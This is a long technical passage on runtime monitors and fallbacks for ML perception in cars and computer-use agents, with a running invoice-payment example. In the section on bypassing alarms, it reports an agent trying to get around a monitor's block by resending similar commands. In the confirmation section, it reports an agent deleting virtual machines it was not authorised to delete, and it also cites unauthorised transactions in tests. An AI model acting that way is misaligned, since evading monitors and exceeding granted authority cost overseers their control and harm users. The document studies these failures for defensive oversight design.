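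Novelty detectors are still worth having, for a different reason: they flag input on which the network's accuracy is untested, and a safety case depends on tests. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a network can reasonably be expected to perform well close to its training data, but might not where no training data lie nearby. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for building and comparing novelty detectors, treats any answer on unfamiliar input as unreliable, whatever the network's confidence. Such an answer may well be right, as the washed-out cat shows, but nobody has tested how often it is.

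Suppose the vendor of the accounting program redesigns the invoice form. The agent may read every new invoice correctly, but the company measured the agent's error rate on the old form and has no evidence for the new one. The same applies to any monitor the company tuned to catch the agent's errors, because the company measured its miss rate on the old form too.

The runway study, which Guérin co-wrote, shows this happening. When the researchers added strong noise to the pictures, the network made errors on 82% of them. The internal-signal monitor caught only 6% of those errors, compared with 20% of errors on the undamaged pictures. The novelty detector rejected every noisy picture. In medium fog, it caught 76% of the errors but also flagged 79% of the correct readings, so it was good at detecting the fog but useless for telling right readings from wrong ones. With a medium "frosted" blur,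 it flagged only about a fifth of the pictures.

A novelty alarm therefore means that the system has left the conditions its tests cover, while an alarm from an error detector means that this answer is probably wrong. Dario and colleagues suggest running the checks on conditions and novelty first, then running the internal-signal monitor on the inputs they accept. The company still has to choose a threshold for novelty and justify it, because no particular brightness turns an ordinary photograph into a novel one.

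### Cross-checks with a second sensor

A second sensor provides a new measurement of the same scene. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares two lists of detected objects, one from a camera and one from a lidar. The monitor first uses the car's speed, steering angle and braking to calculate a zone around the car in its direction of travel. It ignores objects outside this zone and checks whether the two lists agree on the rest.

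The comparison needs some tolerance because the sensors do not record at the same moment. At 60 km/h, a car moves 0.8 metres in 50 milliseconds. If the tolerance is too tight, the monitor raises false alarms, and if it is too loose, the monitor may mistake two different pedestrians for the same one. The researchers tested the method on a model car in a laboratory, so its miss rate on real roads is unknown.

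A disagreement between the two sensors' object lists shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. If both sensors miss the same object, the lists agree and the monitor raises no alarm. The check also covers only what both sensors can measure. Ferreira and colleagues point out that it suits geometric questions, such as where an object is. A lidar cannot check whether the camera software misread a speed limit of 30 as 80.

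The second sensor can be on another car or at the roadside. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose that cars and roadside sensors use radio to share data about the objects they detect. A monitor would merge these reports into a common picture and compare each car's view with it. Low sun that blinds one car's camera may not affect a roadside camera facing the other way. But a monitor outside the car receives only what the car transmits, and may receive it too late to help. A monitor inside the car has access to more data but may compete with the driving software for computing power. Castelino and colleagues suggest combining the two, with the on-board monitor handling critical checks such as sensor health.

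### Simple checkers with provable limits

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex component with a simple one that engineers can verify. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a 2008 dissertation, Crenshaw calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

The complex controller normally runs the system. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from its current state, and switches to the simple controller before that stops being true. The safety guarantee depends only on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex one.

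The monitor needs to know the system's true state, such as the distance to the car ahead, but the perception model's estimate of that state is what is in doubt. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for missed obstacles with a simpler detector that works on lidar data. The detector does not need to distinguish a pedestrian from a post, because emergency braking only requires knowing that something solid is in the way.

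*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) works out the sizes and distances at which one detection algorithm always finds an obstacle. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies this result to air taxis and states that, under certain conditions, the algorithm always detects an obstacle if two consecutive laser points return from it.

A simplified calculation shows what this means for a car. If neighbouring laser beams are an angle *θ* apart (0.2 degrees in this example), the gap between them at distance *D* is *D* tan *θ*. An upright flat surface at least two gaps high will catch at least two beams wherever it sits.

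| Distance | Smallest height with guaranteed detection |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 14 cm |
| 36 m | 25 cm |
| 50 m | 35 cm |
| 100 m | 70 cm |

The car in the earlier braking example needed about 36 metres to stop from 60 km/h. At that speed, the engineers can guarantee a timely stop with this lidar only for obstacles at least 25 centimetres high, though the lidar may detect lower ones.

The guarantee also requires that, within the lidar's stated range, a missing return always means the laser met no solid surface. A dark surface that absorbs the pulse would break this condition, and fog might too. The company therefore needs another way to establish that the proof's conditions hold while the car is driving.

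A proof also covers only the property the engineers chose. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked for unsafe driving detected none of the resulting mission failures in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in 44% of runs, the same as with no monitor. A different monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete the mission raised this to 73%.

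The invoice agent could have a Simplex check too. A short program would compare the account number in each payment with the company's register of suppliers and save the payment as a draft if it found no match. This would stop payments to unregistered accounts, whatever the agent had misread. It would still allow a payment of the wrong amount, or one to the wrong registered supplier.

### Checking a click against the program's own records

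The label check described earlier for the DOM can also work in desktop programs, through the accessibility tree. This is the operating system's record of on-screen elements, which screen readers use to describe a program to blind people.

The agent has to state its target in words as well as give a position. If the stated target is "Save draft", the software looks up the element at that position and compares its name and type with the statement. If the element is "Pay now", the software blocks the click. Blur and downscaling do not affect the lookup, so the software can catch a click that would land on the neighbouring button.

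This comparison cannot catch a wrong decision. If the agent misreads an invoice as approved and chooses "Pay now", the stated target still matches the element. Even a program that provides such a record may leave buttons unlabelled or give two buttons the same name. The page may also change between the lookup and the click. Where the program allows it, the software can avoid this last problem by activating the chosen element through the tree instead of clicking a screen position.

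A second check can follow the action. After the agent clicks "Save draft", software confirms that a new draft exists and that no payment has gone out. This catches clicks that did nothing or that a pop-up intercepted. The check is more reliable if it reads the saved record from the program's database, because the agent could misread a second screenshot the same way as the first. It should also compare the record with the original invoice, because an amount the agent misread would still match what it meant to enter.

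Checking afterwards is enough for a draft, which the company can correct, but it helps with a payment only if the money has not yet left the bank.

### A second model as critic

Rules cannot easily decide whether a click makes sense for the task. A developer can instead give the screenshot, the instruction and the proposed action to a second model and ask it to approve or reject the action. The developer can also have the second model read the invoice without seeing the agent's answer, then compare the two readings. This prevents the agent's answer from influencing the second model, but it works only when the answers are easy to compare, as amounts are.

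*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested a simple version of this comparison on text questions. A judge model marked other models' answers as correct if they matched its own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it sometimes made the same mistakes and marked them as correct. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

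A miss is a more serious problem for a monitor than a false alarm, so a company that uses a small, cheap model to check a stronger agent should expect many false alarms. A monitor as strong as the agent raises fewer, but it may share more of the agent's errors.

### When the monitor fails with the model

A monitor is independent of a model to the extent that the causes of the model's errors do not also make the monitor fail. A monitor with separate code can still fail at the same time as the model if both depend on the same camera, and two models trained on similar data may both misread the same unusual button. Models from the same family also share a basic design and training methods.

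Kim and colleagues measured how much language models' errors overlap. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

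Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the agreement among accurate models, since they would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Different brand names also don't show that models are independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

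More recent results on text are no better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

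Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often two models make the same mistake, because they often include one especially plausible wrong option. Two models that misread an invoice amount could produce many different numbers. They are most likely to produce the same wrong number when the image itself is misleading, for example when downscaling has made an 8 look like a 3.

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, studied 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about images. On the main test, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. To see what this means, suppose that two models are each wrong on a share *p* of the questions and that their errors have correlation *r*. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong with probability

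*p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.2, this is 20% for independent models, 62% for models from different families and 74% for models from the same family. A critic from another family is better than one from the agent's own family, but still far from independent. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models together were equivalent to only about three independent voters.

Part of this correlation arises because some questions are hard for every model. It is still just as much of a problem for a monitor, which has to work on the hard cases. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low error correlations between models with different architectures on college-level questions with images. The models and questions differed from Bugaud's, so a company can't assume that either result applies to its own agent and critic.

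Models also tend to ignore the same parts of the same images. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much the probabilities of six models' answers changed. They hardly changed on 40% to 97% of the images, depending on the model and the test. The models tended to show little change on the same images, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, and 0.37 for models from different families. Zhang also shows six images on which three models were all wrong with more than 99% confidence, but these are hand-picked examples from fairly small models, so they don't show how common such cases are. If one of those models had checked another's answer on these images, neither its own reading of the image nor its confidence would have given a reason for an alarm.

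Giving the monitor different evidence from the agent's is therefore likely to help more than using a monitor from a different vendor. For example, a lookup in the accessibility tree uses neither the agent's screenshot nor its training data. If the monitor has to be a vision model, the developer can at least give it a new, full-resolution image of the button, in case the agent's image was outdated or downscaled.

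The company can measure how often the agent and the monitor still fail together by running both on the same invoices and counting how many of the agent's errors the monitor misses. Multiplying their separate error rates would understate the risk if their errors coincide. The company also cannot use a miss rate measured on another agent, because that agent's errors may be easier for this monitor to catch. The test has to be large, because an agent that misreads 1% of invoices makes only about 100 errors in 10,000.

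## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the fallback

The company can use those errors to set the alarm threshold. Suppose it has found 99 invoices that the agent misread, and the monitor has given each one a risk score. The score could be a probe's output, an autoencoder's novelty score or the spread of clicks that *SafeGround* computes. If the company is willing to miss 10% of future errors, it sets the alarm to go off at any score at or above the tenth smallest of the 99.

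### A threshold with a bounded miss rate

For *n* known failures and a permitted miss rate ε, the alarm goes off at or above the *k*-th smallest score, where

*k* = ⌊ε(*n* + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean the whole part of the number. With 99 failures and ε = 0.1, *k* is 10.

This works because, if the next failure is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. The alarm misses the failure only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/100. In general the probability is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is never more than ε. Ties can only lower this probability, because a score equal to the threshold also sets off the alarm.

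This is a form of conformal prediction. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects, in most cases with only about 50 examples of unsafe situations. The method assumes that the known failures and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It does not require a good score, but a poor one causes more false alarms. If the scores were random numbers, the alarm would meet the 10% limit by flagging about 90% of correct actions. In many of the paper's tests, fewer than 1% of safe situations set off the alarm.

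The number of known failures limits how low the miss rate can go. If ε(*n* + 1) is less than 1, *k* is zero, and the company can meet the limit only by raising an alarm every time. A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 failures, a 1% limit 99, and a 0.1% limit 999. An agent that misreads 1% of invoices would have to process about 100,000 of them to produce 999 failures.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses the same failures to build the detector and to set its threshold, because failures are so scarce. A person watches a drone fly and stops any flight that looks unsafe. The detector then raises an alarm when a new flight comes close enough to a state where the person intervened. The researchers take one state from each failed flight, so the limit applies to flights rather than video frames. For the invoice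 agent, the company could likewise take the highest score from each misread invoice, however many clicks the invoice needed.

The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 99 failures the company might have collected. Feldman and colleagues note that the true miss rate for any one set follows a beta distribution, which in this example gives a 6% chance that the rate is above 15%. If the company sets the alarm at the fifth smallest score instead, it can be about 97% sure that the true miss rate is below 10%, but it will get more false alarms. A safety case should state whether it claims 10% on average or 10% with a given confidence.

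Misses can also come in clusters, because the limit applies to each failure separately. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will probably never have a second collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. They found little clustering in two sets of driving data. Clustering may be worse with invoices. If a supplier changes the design of its invoices, the agent may misread all of them the same way, and the monitor may miss every error.

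### Why degraded sensing breaks the guarantee

Suppose the 99 failures came from full-resolution screenshots and gave a threshold of 0.30. A software update then starts shrinking the screenshots. Some 8s now look exactly like 3s, and the agent misreads them without any sign of doubt. Half of the new errors score below 0.30, so the alarm misses them. The calculation still gives a miss rate of 10% because it uses only the old scores.

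Conformal prediction can become much less reliable on data from a new source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict kidney disease, used it to produce sets of possible answers. The sets should have included the right answer for 90% of patients, but they did so for only 22% to 25% of patients from a different source.

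Some methods readjust the threshold as results come in. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested one on multiple-choice questions with ten options. When the questions changed, a fixed threshold's miss rate roughly quadrupled, while the adjusting method's stayed close to its 10% target. But the adjusting method kept nearly nine of the ten options as possible answers, and an operator watching its miss rate would have seen almost no sign of the change. An alarm that adjusted itself this way could flag most of the agent's actions. It would also need prompt feedback on which actions were wrong, and the company may not hear about a wrong payment until a supplier complains.

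No method can foresee when a change will happen. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) therefore requires a method to stay far enough below its limit on the miss rate to allow for the miss that a sudden change would cause. With a 10% limit, the method can't give a useful prediction until about the tenth case.

Calibrating each known condition separately is more practical for the invoice agent. The company could collect 99 failures on full-size screenshots and 99 on shrunken ones, and the software would apply the threshold for the screenshot's size. If the company has collected no failures in a condition, no threshold comes with a guarantee there. A novelty alarm should then directly trigger a fallback, however low the risk score is.

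### What an alarm gains and costs

A miss rate does not show what happens after the alarm. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that do. Let *S* be a score for how safe the outcome is after the system acts on an input, and *M* a score for how much of its task the system completes. Averaged over the operational design domain:

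- safety gain = *S* with the monitor − *S* without it;
- residual hazard = *S* with perfect perception − *S* with the monitor;
- availability cost = *M* without the monitor − *M* with it.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. In the simplest scoring, a missed error costs one point of safety and a false alarm costs one point of availability. For the earlier example of 100 actions, 20 of them wrong, this gives:

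| Alarm threshold | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 15% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

In the same scoring, the three runway monitors together had an availability cost of about 0.3, as Dario and colleagues report.

This scoring treats all errors as equally harmful and all alarms as equally disruptive. Guérin and colleagues show how misleading that can be with a simulated car that meets a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. The monitor checks the contrast of the camera image and looks for detected objects that appear implausibly suddenly. Any alarm stops the car. The researchers ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke and sun flare, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

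| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors and false alarms | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor prevented only half of the collisions in the simulation, and the car spent most of its time standing still. Measuring detection errors instead gave a more favourable estimate, in which the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability. The car stood still for so long because any alarm ended the drive, so a single false alarm used up all the remaining time. With the same alarms, a car that slowed down and then continued would have lost much less availability.

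A false alarm can also make a system less safe. In another test, a drone that had lost its position had to land in a city. Its model looked for landing areas in a low-resolution image, and the monitor checked each one again at full resolution. If the monitor rejected them all, the drone cut its motors and opened a parachute where it was. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when measured by the unsafe areas it rejected, but only 0.108 when measured by where the drone came down, because rejecting a good area sometimes left nothing better than the parachute.

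### A graded list of fallbacks

A company can choose the fallback by comparing its cost with the loss it is likely to prevent. If an action has a probability *p* of being wrong, an error costs *L*, and the fallback catches a share *q* of errors at a cost of *c*, the fallback is worth using when

*p* > *c* / (*qL*).

Suppose a wrong payment costs the company £500 on average. A clerk's check costs £1 and catches 80% of errors, so it is worth paying for when the chance of an error is above 0.25%. A second reading by the model costs 1p and catches 20%, so it is worth paying for above 0.01%. The agent should therefore read nearly every payment twice and send only the riskier ones to the clerk. Unlike the conformal threshold, this calculation needs calibrated probabilities.

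The table lists fallbacks for an agent from the least to the most disruptive, with their counterparts in a car.

| Agent | Car | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Take a new screenshot or zoom in | Wash the lens, or slow down to gain time to look | The model misreads a clear picture again |
| Switch to another input source | Rely on radar when glare blinds the camera | Both sources contain the same error |
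| Allow only reversible actions | Drive slower and stop changing lanes | The task cannot wait for the irreversible step |
| Ask a person | Issue a transition demand | Nobody answers, or the person approves without looking |
| Stop and restore a saved state | Come to a standstill in a minimal risk condition | The action has already had effects elsewhere |

Agents and cars differ most in the last row. Software can often restore a document or a whole virtual machine to an earlier state, but a car can't undo its last ten seconds of driving.

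*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that respond once a problem is clear and methods that prepare while it is still uncertain. For example, a driver approaching a crossing hidden by a parked van gets ready to brake before anyone appears. An agent can prepare similarly by leaving the irreversible step until last. If it enters all the day's invoices as drafts before paying any, it can still correct a misreading it discovers halfway through.

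An alarm that comes too late achieves little. Tsai and Hariri also tested a monitor that checked only whether their simulated car was currently breaking a mission rule. It detected 41% of the mission failures and triggered about 30 fallbacks per run, but the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. The monitor often intervened after the car's chances of finishing had already fallen sharply.

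Retries can let through more errors than the threshold was set to allow. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of errors, and after each alarm the agent looks again, misreads the amount again and gets a new, independent score. If the agent is allowed three attempts, the chance that a wrong amount gets through rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The company should limit the number of retries and calibrate the threshold on the whole sequence of attempts.

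The agent must also be unable to bypass the alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model blocked an agent's command and told it not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. A company can't assume that its own agent will behave as well as Astra, so the software that carries out the agent's clicks should enforce the block.

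### What the invoice agent does after an alarm

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm over the amount on an approved invoice. The company could specify this sequence:

1. The software takes a new full-resolution screenshot, enlarges the amount and has the model read it once more.
2. Whatever the result, the software compares the amount with the text stored in the PDF or with the purchase order. If they match, the agent continues.
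3. If they differ, or there is nothing to compare, the software withdraws permission to pay this invoice. The agent saves a draft and moves on to the next one.
4. A clerk receives the draft with the original invoice beside it. If the clerk doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the draft stays unpaid.
5. If the agent cannot tell whether an earlier click took effect, it stops. The software checks the list of payments before it restores anything.

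The comparison in the second step matters because a model may repeat its mistake. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes an early computer-use agent, reports that Operator often made mistakes with random-looking strings such as Bitcoin wallet addresses, which it almost always read from the screen instead of copying and pasting. Newer models read text better, but a bank account number is a similar string, and copying and pasting it avoids the need to read it visually.

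This sequence mostly delays one invoice at a time. If every alarm stopped the agent until a clerk restarted it, one false alarm at 6 p.m. could hold up all the work until the next morning, much as the simulated car lost the rest of its drive.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping in a live lane can be a dangerous fallback because other vehicles may hit the stationary car. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes from October 2025 in which a Tesla Model 3 had stopped on a motorway at night. In Florida, a lorry hit the car in the centre lane and knocked it into another lorry, and in Arizona, a pickup truck hit the car. Both Tesla drivers died. Driver assistance was engaged in both cars, but Tesla blacked out the accounts of the crashes in its reports to the regulator, so the public record doesn't show whether a fallback caused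 either stop.

Stopping the invoice agent is dangerous just after it clicks "Pay now". If the page freezes and the monitor stops the agent at that point, the bank may or may not have received the payment. Restoring the agent's computer to its state before the click does not change the bank's records, so the company may pay twice when the agent starts again. A unique reference number for each payment prevents this if the bank rejects a second payment with the same number. Without this safeguard, somebody has to check with the bank before the agent continues.

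Stopping halfway can also leave records that contradict each other. If the agent is replacing a supplier's old account number in two places and stops after the first, the next payment may go to either account. The company could let the agent finish both changes before it stops, or have the program save both or neither. The company should mark in advance the points where the agent can safely stop.

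### Handing over to a person

A driver normally has 10 seconds to respond to a transition demand under UN Regulation 157. The clerk has 30 minutes, but has to spend some of that time working out what the agent was doing. Meanwhile, the page may change or the login may expire. If the clerk approves after 25 minutes and the agent clicks the position it chose earlier, the agent is relying on an outdated screenshot. The approval should therefore cover a specific supplier, account and amount, and the software should check all three again just before the payment.

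The clerk also needs evidence that does not come from the agent. If the agent has misread £1,850 as £1,350, the question "Pay £1,350 to this supplier?" contains the same mistake and gives the clerk no way to notice it.

The number of alarms matters as much as the time each one takes. Suppose the agent handles 500 invoices a day and misreads 1% of them, and the monitor misses 10% of the misread invoices and raises false alarms on 10% of the rest. The clerk will receive about 54 alarms a day, but only 4 or 5 will be real. At three minutes each, they will take 2.7 hours. Since approving the invoice is correct about 11 times out of 12, the clerk may start doing it out of habit.

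If the monitor misses a share *m* of errors and the clerk wrongly approves a share *h* of those it catches, the share that gets through is

*m* + (1 − *m*)*h*.

With *m* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.3, this is 37%, although the monitor misses only 10%. A lower alarm threshold reduces *m* but produces more false alarms, which may increase *h*, so beyond some point a more sensitive monitor can make the whole system less safe. The company can measure *h* by adding a few invoices with known errors to the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk approves.

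### How often agents ask for confirmation

OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask before actions such as buying something or sending an email. On 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, on average. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The 92% doesn't measure whether users noticed the mistake when asked. If both figures applied to the same tasks, users would have had to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked about, which seems optimistic.

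Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes instructions that told Operator to ask before the final step of a task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. This keeps the number of questions down, but an error from an early step may be hard to spot by the time the agent asks.

Later models have improved most on high-stakes actions. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 100% for financial transactions and 91.0% overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. The GPT-5.6 card reports scores of 0.98 to 1.00 for financial transactions and 0.93 to 0.94 for confirmations in general. If a score of 0.98 means that the agent fails to ask before one payment in 50, the invoice agent needs software that requires confirmation. OpenAI also tests whether agents ask for permission they do not need.

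The same card describes a case in which the agent did not ask. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the agent couldn't find them, it chose numbers 5, 6 and 7 instead and started deleting. It stopped when the user objected, but unsaved work on one machine may already have been lost.

For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gave agents office tasks with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files, with and without a policy on when to ask for confirmation. The card measures the outcomes of these tasks rather than the questions the agents asked.

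| Unwanted outcomes | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all kinds | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy helped the less careful model far more. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases. The rate should be lower in ordinary office work, because OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes. The tests also do not separate misread screens from bad decisions.

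### How often agents pause and people interrupt

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex goals, Claude stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. The comparison covers 500,000 sessions, according to a figure caption reproduced by MarketNews.

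Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations. The figures show that Claude often pauses, but not whether it pauses at the right moments. Asking which of two designs the user prefers counts as a pause, and Claude doesn't pause when it confidently misreads a situation.

The study also found that new users let Claude Code act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so they seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That can work for code, since a programmer can usually undo a change. If a payment would otherwise leave the bank a second after the click, the company would have to hold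 it long enough for someone to cancel it.

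## Comparisons in driving and robotics

Every fallback depends on an alarm, so a company needs to know which kind of monitor catches the most errors. Running several monitors on the same failures is the fairest way to compare them. Researchers have done this with simulated cars, recorded drives and robot arms, but the best monitor differed between studies.

### A small driving network in a simulator

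Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested monitors on DAVE-2, a small neural network from 2016 that steers a car from camera images. The network was trained only on sunny drives. The car drove round a simulated track at about 30 mph, and leaving the road counted as a failure. The test set contained 265 failures of three kinds: some happened in extreme conditions such as snow at night, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and the rest in sunshine with networks that researchers had deliberately made faulty.

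Two of the monitors, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, measure how much the steering angle varies between networks or between runs of the same network. A third, SelfOracle, is an autoencoder that flags images unlike the sunny ones it learned to reconstruct. The fourth, ThirdEye, computes its score from attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influenced the network. Each monitor raised an alarm when its score rose well above its usual level on a sunny lap.

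The first figure in each cell of the table is the miss rate, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds before the car left the road. The second is precision, the share of alarms that were correct, which the study reports instead of a false alarm rate.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 0%, 42% | 11%, 91% | 8%, 100% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0%, 42% | 8%, 96% | 5%, 100% |
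| Ensemble of 50 | 0%, 100% | 10%, 91% | 7%, 98% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 4%, 22% | 17%, 26% | 5%, 63% |
| SelfOracle | 5%, 72% | 16%, 44% | 43%, 65% |
| ThirdEye | 6%, 19% | 25%, 12% | 5%, 43% |

The ensembles did best overall, but by less than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, they caught most failures without any false alarms, even with few networks. In extreme weather, however, 58% of the smaller ensembles' alarms were false. SelfOracle also beat these ensembles in extreme weather, by 92 to 87, on the study's combined score, which gives misses more weight than false alarms.

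SelfOracle did much worse on the faulty networks. It uses only the image, and a sunny road looks ordinary whichever network is driving. It missed 59% of these networks' failures three seconds ahead but only 18% one second ahead, probably because the road looks unusual from a car that is about to leave it.

The ensembles also gave earlier warnings. Across all three kinds of failure, the ensemble of 10 missed none one second ahead, 2% two seconds ahead and 12% three seconds ahead. SelfOracle missed 6%, 21% and 36%. An earlier study in the same simulator had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at this speed.

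The ensembles probably did not measure the failing network's own uncertainty, so these results support self-uncertainty less than they seem to. The failures came from an earlier study's recordings. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their ensembles and kept only those that drove reliably in sunshine. The ensemble that judged a faulty network's drive therefore apparently did not include that network, which makes it closer to an external monitor. The experiment can't show whether a faulty network's own uncertainty would have been high.

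### Larger driving models

Later studies tested monitors on models that plan a path through traffic. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) asked whether a monitor needs to read such a model's internals. They used two systems: VAD, which plans a car's path for the next three seconds from camera images, and LaneSegNet, which draws a map of the lanes around the car.

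They compared novelty detectors, probes on the models' hidden states, and external monitors. For VAD, the external monitor was a small network that learned to predict failures from the car's motion, the driving command (such as a left turn) and the path VAD proposed. For LaneSegNet, the external monitor used only the finished map. The table gives each monitor's AUROC. The novelty column shows a detector that used features from the camera images.

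| Failure | Novelty | Probe | External monitor | Probe's and external monitor's inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane map more than 0.5 m off | 0.679 | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Path far from the human driver's, or a new collision | 0.500 | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Path touches the road boundary | – | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Path passes within 1 m of a road user | – | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

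The external monitor outperformed the probe on three kinds of failure and matched it on the fourth. Giving the monitor the hidden states as well did not measurably improve its performance.

VAD's path counted as a failure of the second kind in 31.4% of the 5,119 test frames. If each monitor flags the riskiest 20% of frames, the published figures imply that the probe misses about 51% of failures with a false alarm rate of about 7%, and the external monitor misses about 43% with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Even a perfect monitor flagging 20% of frames would miss 36% of the failures. Each warning covers the next three seconds of driving.

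Part of the external monitor's advantage comes from the way the test defines failure. In the second row, a path usually failed because it averaged more than 2 metres from the path a human driver took, and the external monitor had the proposed path as an input. Advani and colleagues added the last two rows to check for this effect. Failures in those rows depend on road boundaries and other road users. The external monitor had no data on either, but it still matched or beat the probe.

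The probes were small, and a more elaborate one might extract more information from the same hidden states. Researchers continue to develop such monitors. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, presents one that reads a driving model's internal representations without retraining the model. Anyone who proposes such a monitor should compare it with one trained on the model's outputs, because a good score alone does not show that the monitor needed access to the internals.

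This study used recorded data, so VAD's plans never controlled a car. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a monitor whose alarms change what the car does. The monitor predicts collisions from a planner's hidden states and from the predicted paths of other road users relative to the car. Adding these paths improved the monitor substantially. In simulation, braking to a standstill when the predicted risk was high cut the collision rate of a planner called UniAD from 63.9% to 23.7%.

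A collision rate does not count needless stops. *Centaur* (2025) used a broader driving score. The best uncertainty measure caught 62.8% of the planner's failures, but the more failures a measure caught, the more the fallback lowered the driving score, because the fallback paths were so cautious. A monitor that looks useful when judged by collision rate could therefore look harmful when judged by driving score.

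### A monitor made of readable rules

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents an external monitor that predicts whether an object detector will miss something. It bases the prediction on eight operating conditions: the weather, the type of scene, the time of day, and five measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast. It never analyses what is in the picture.

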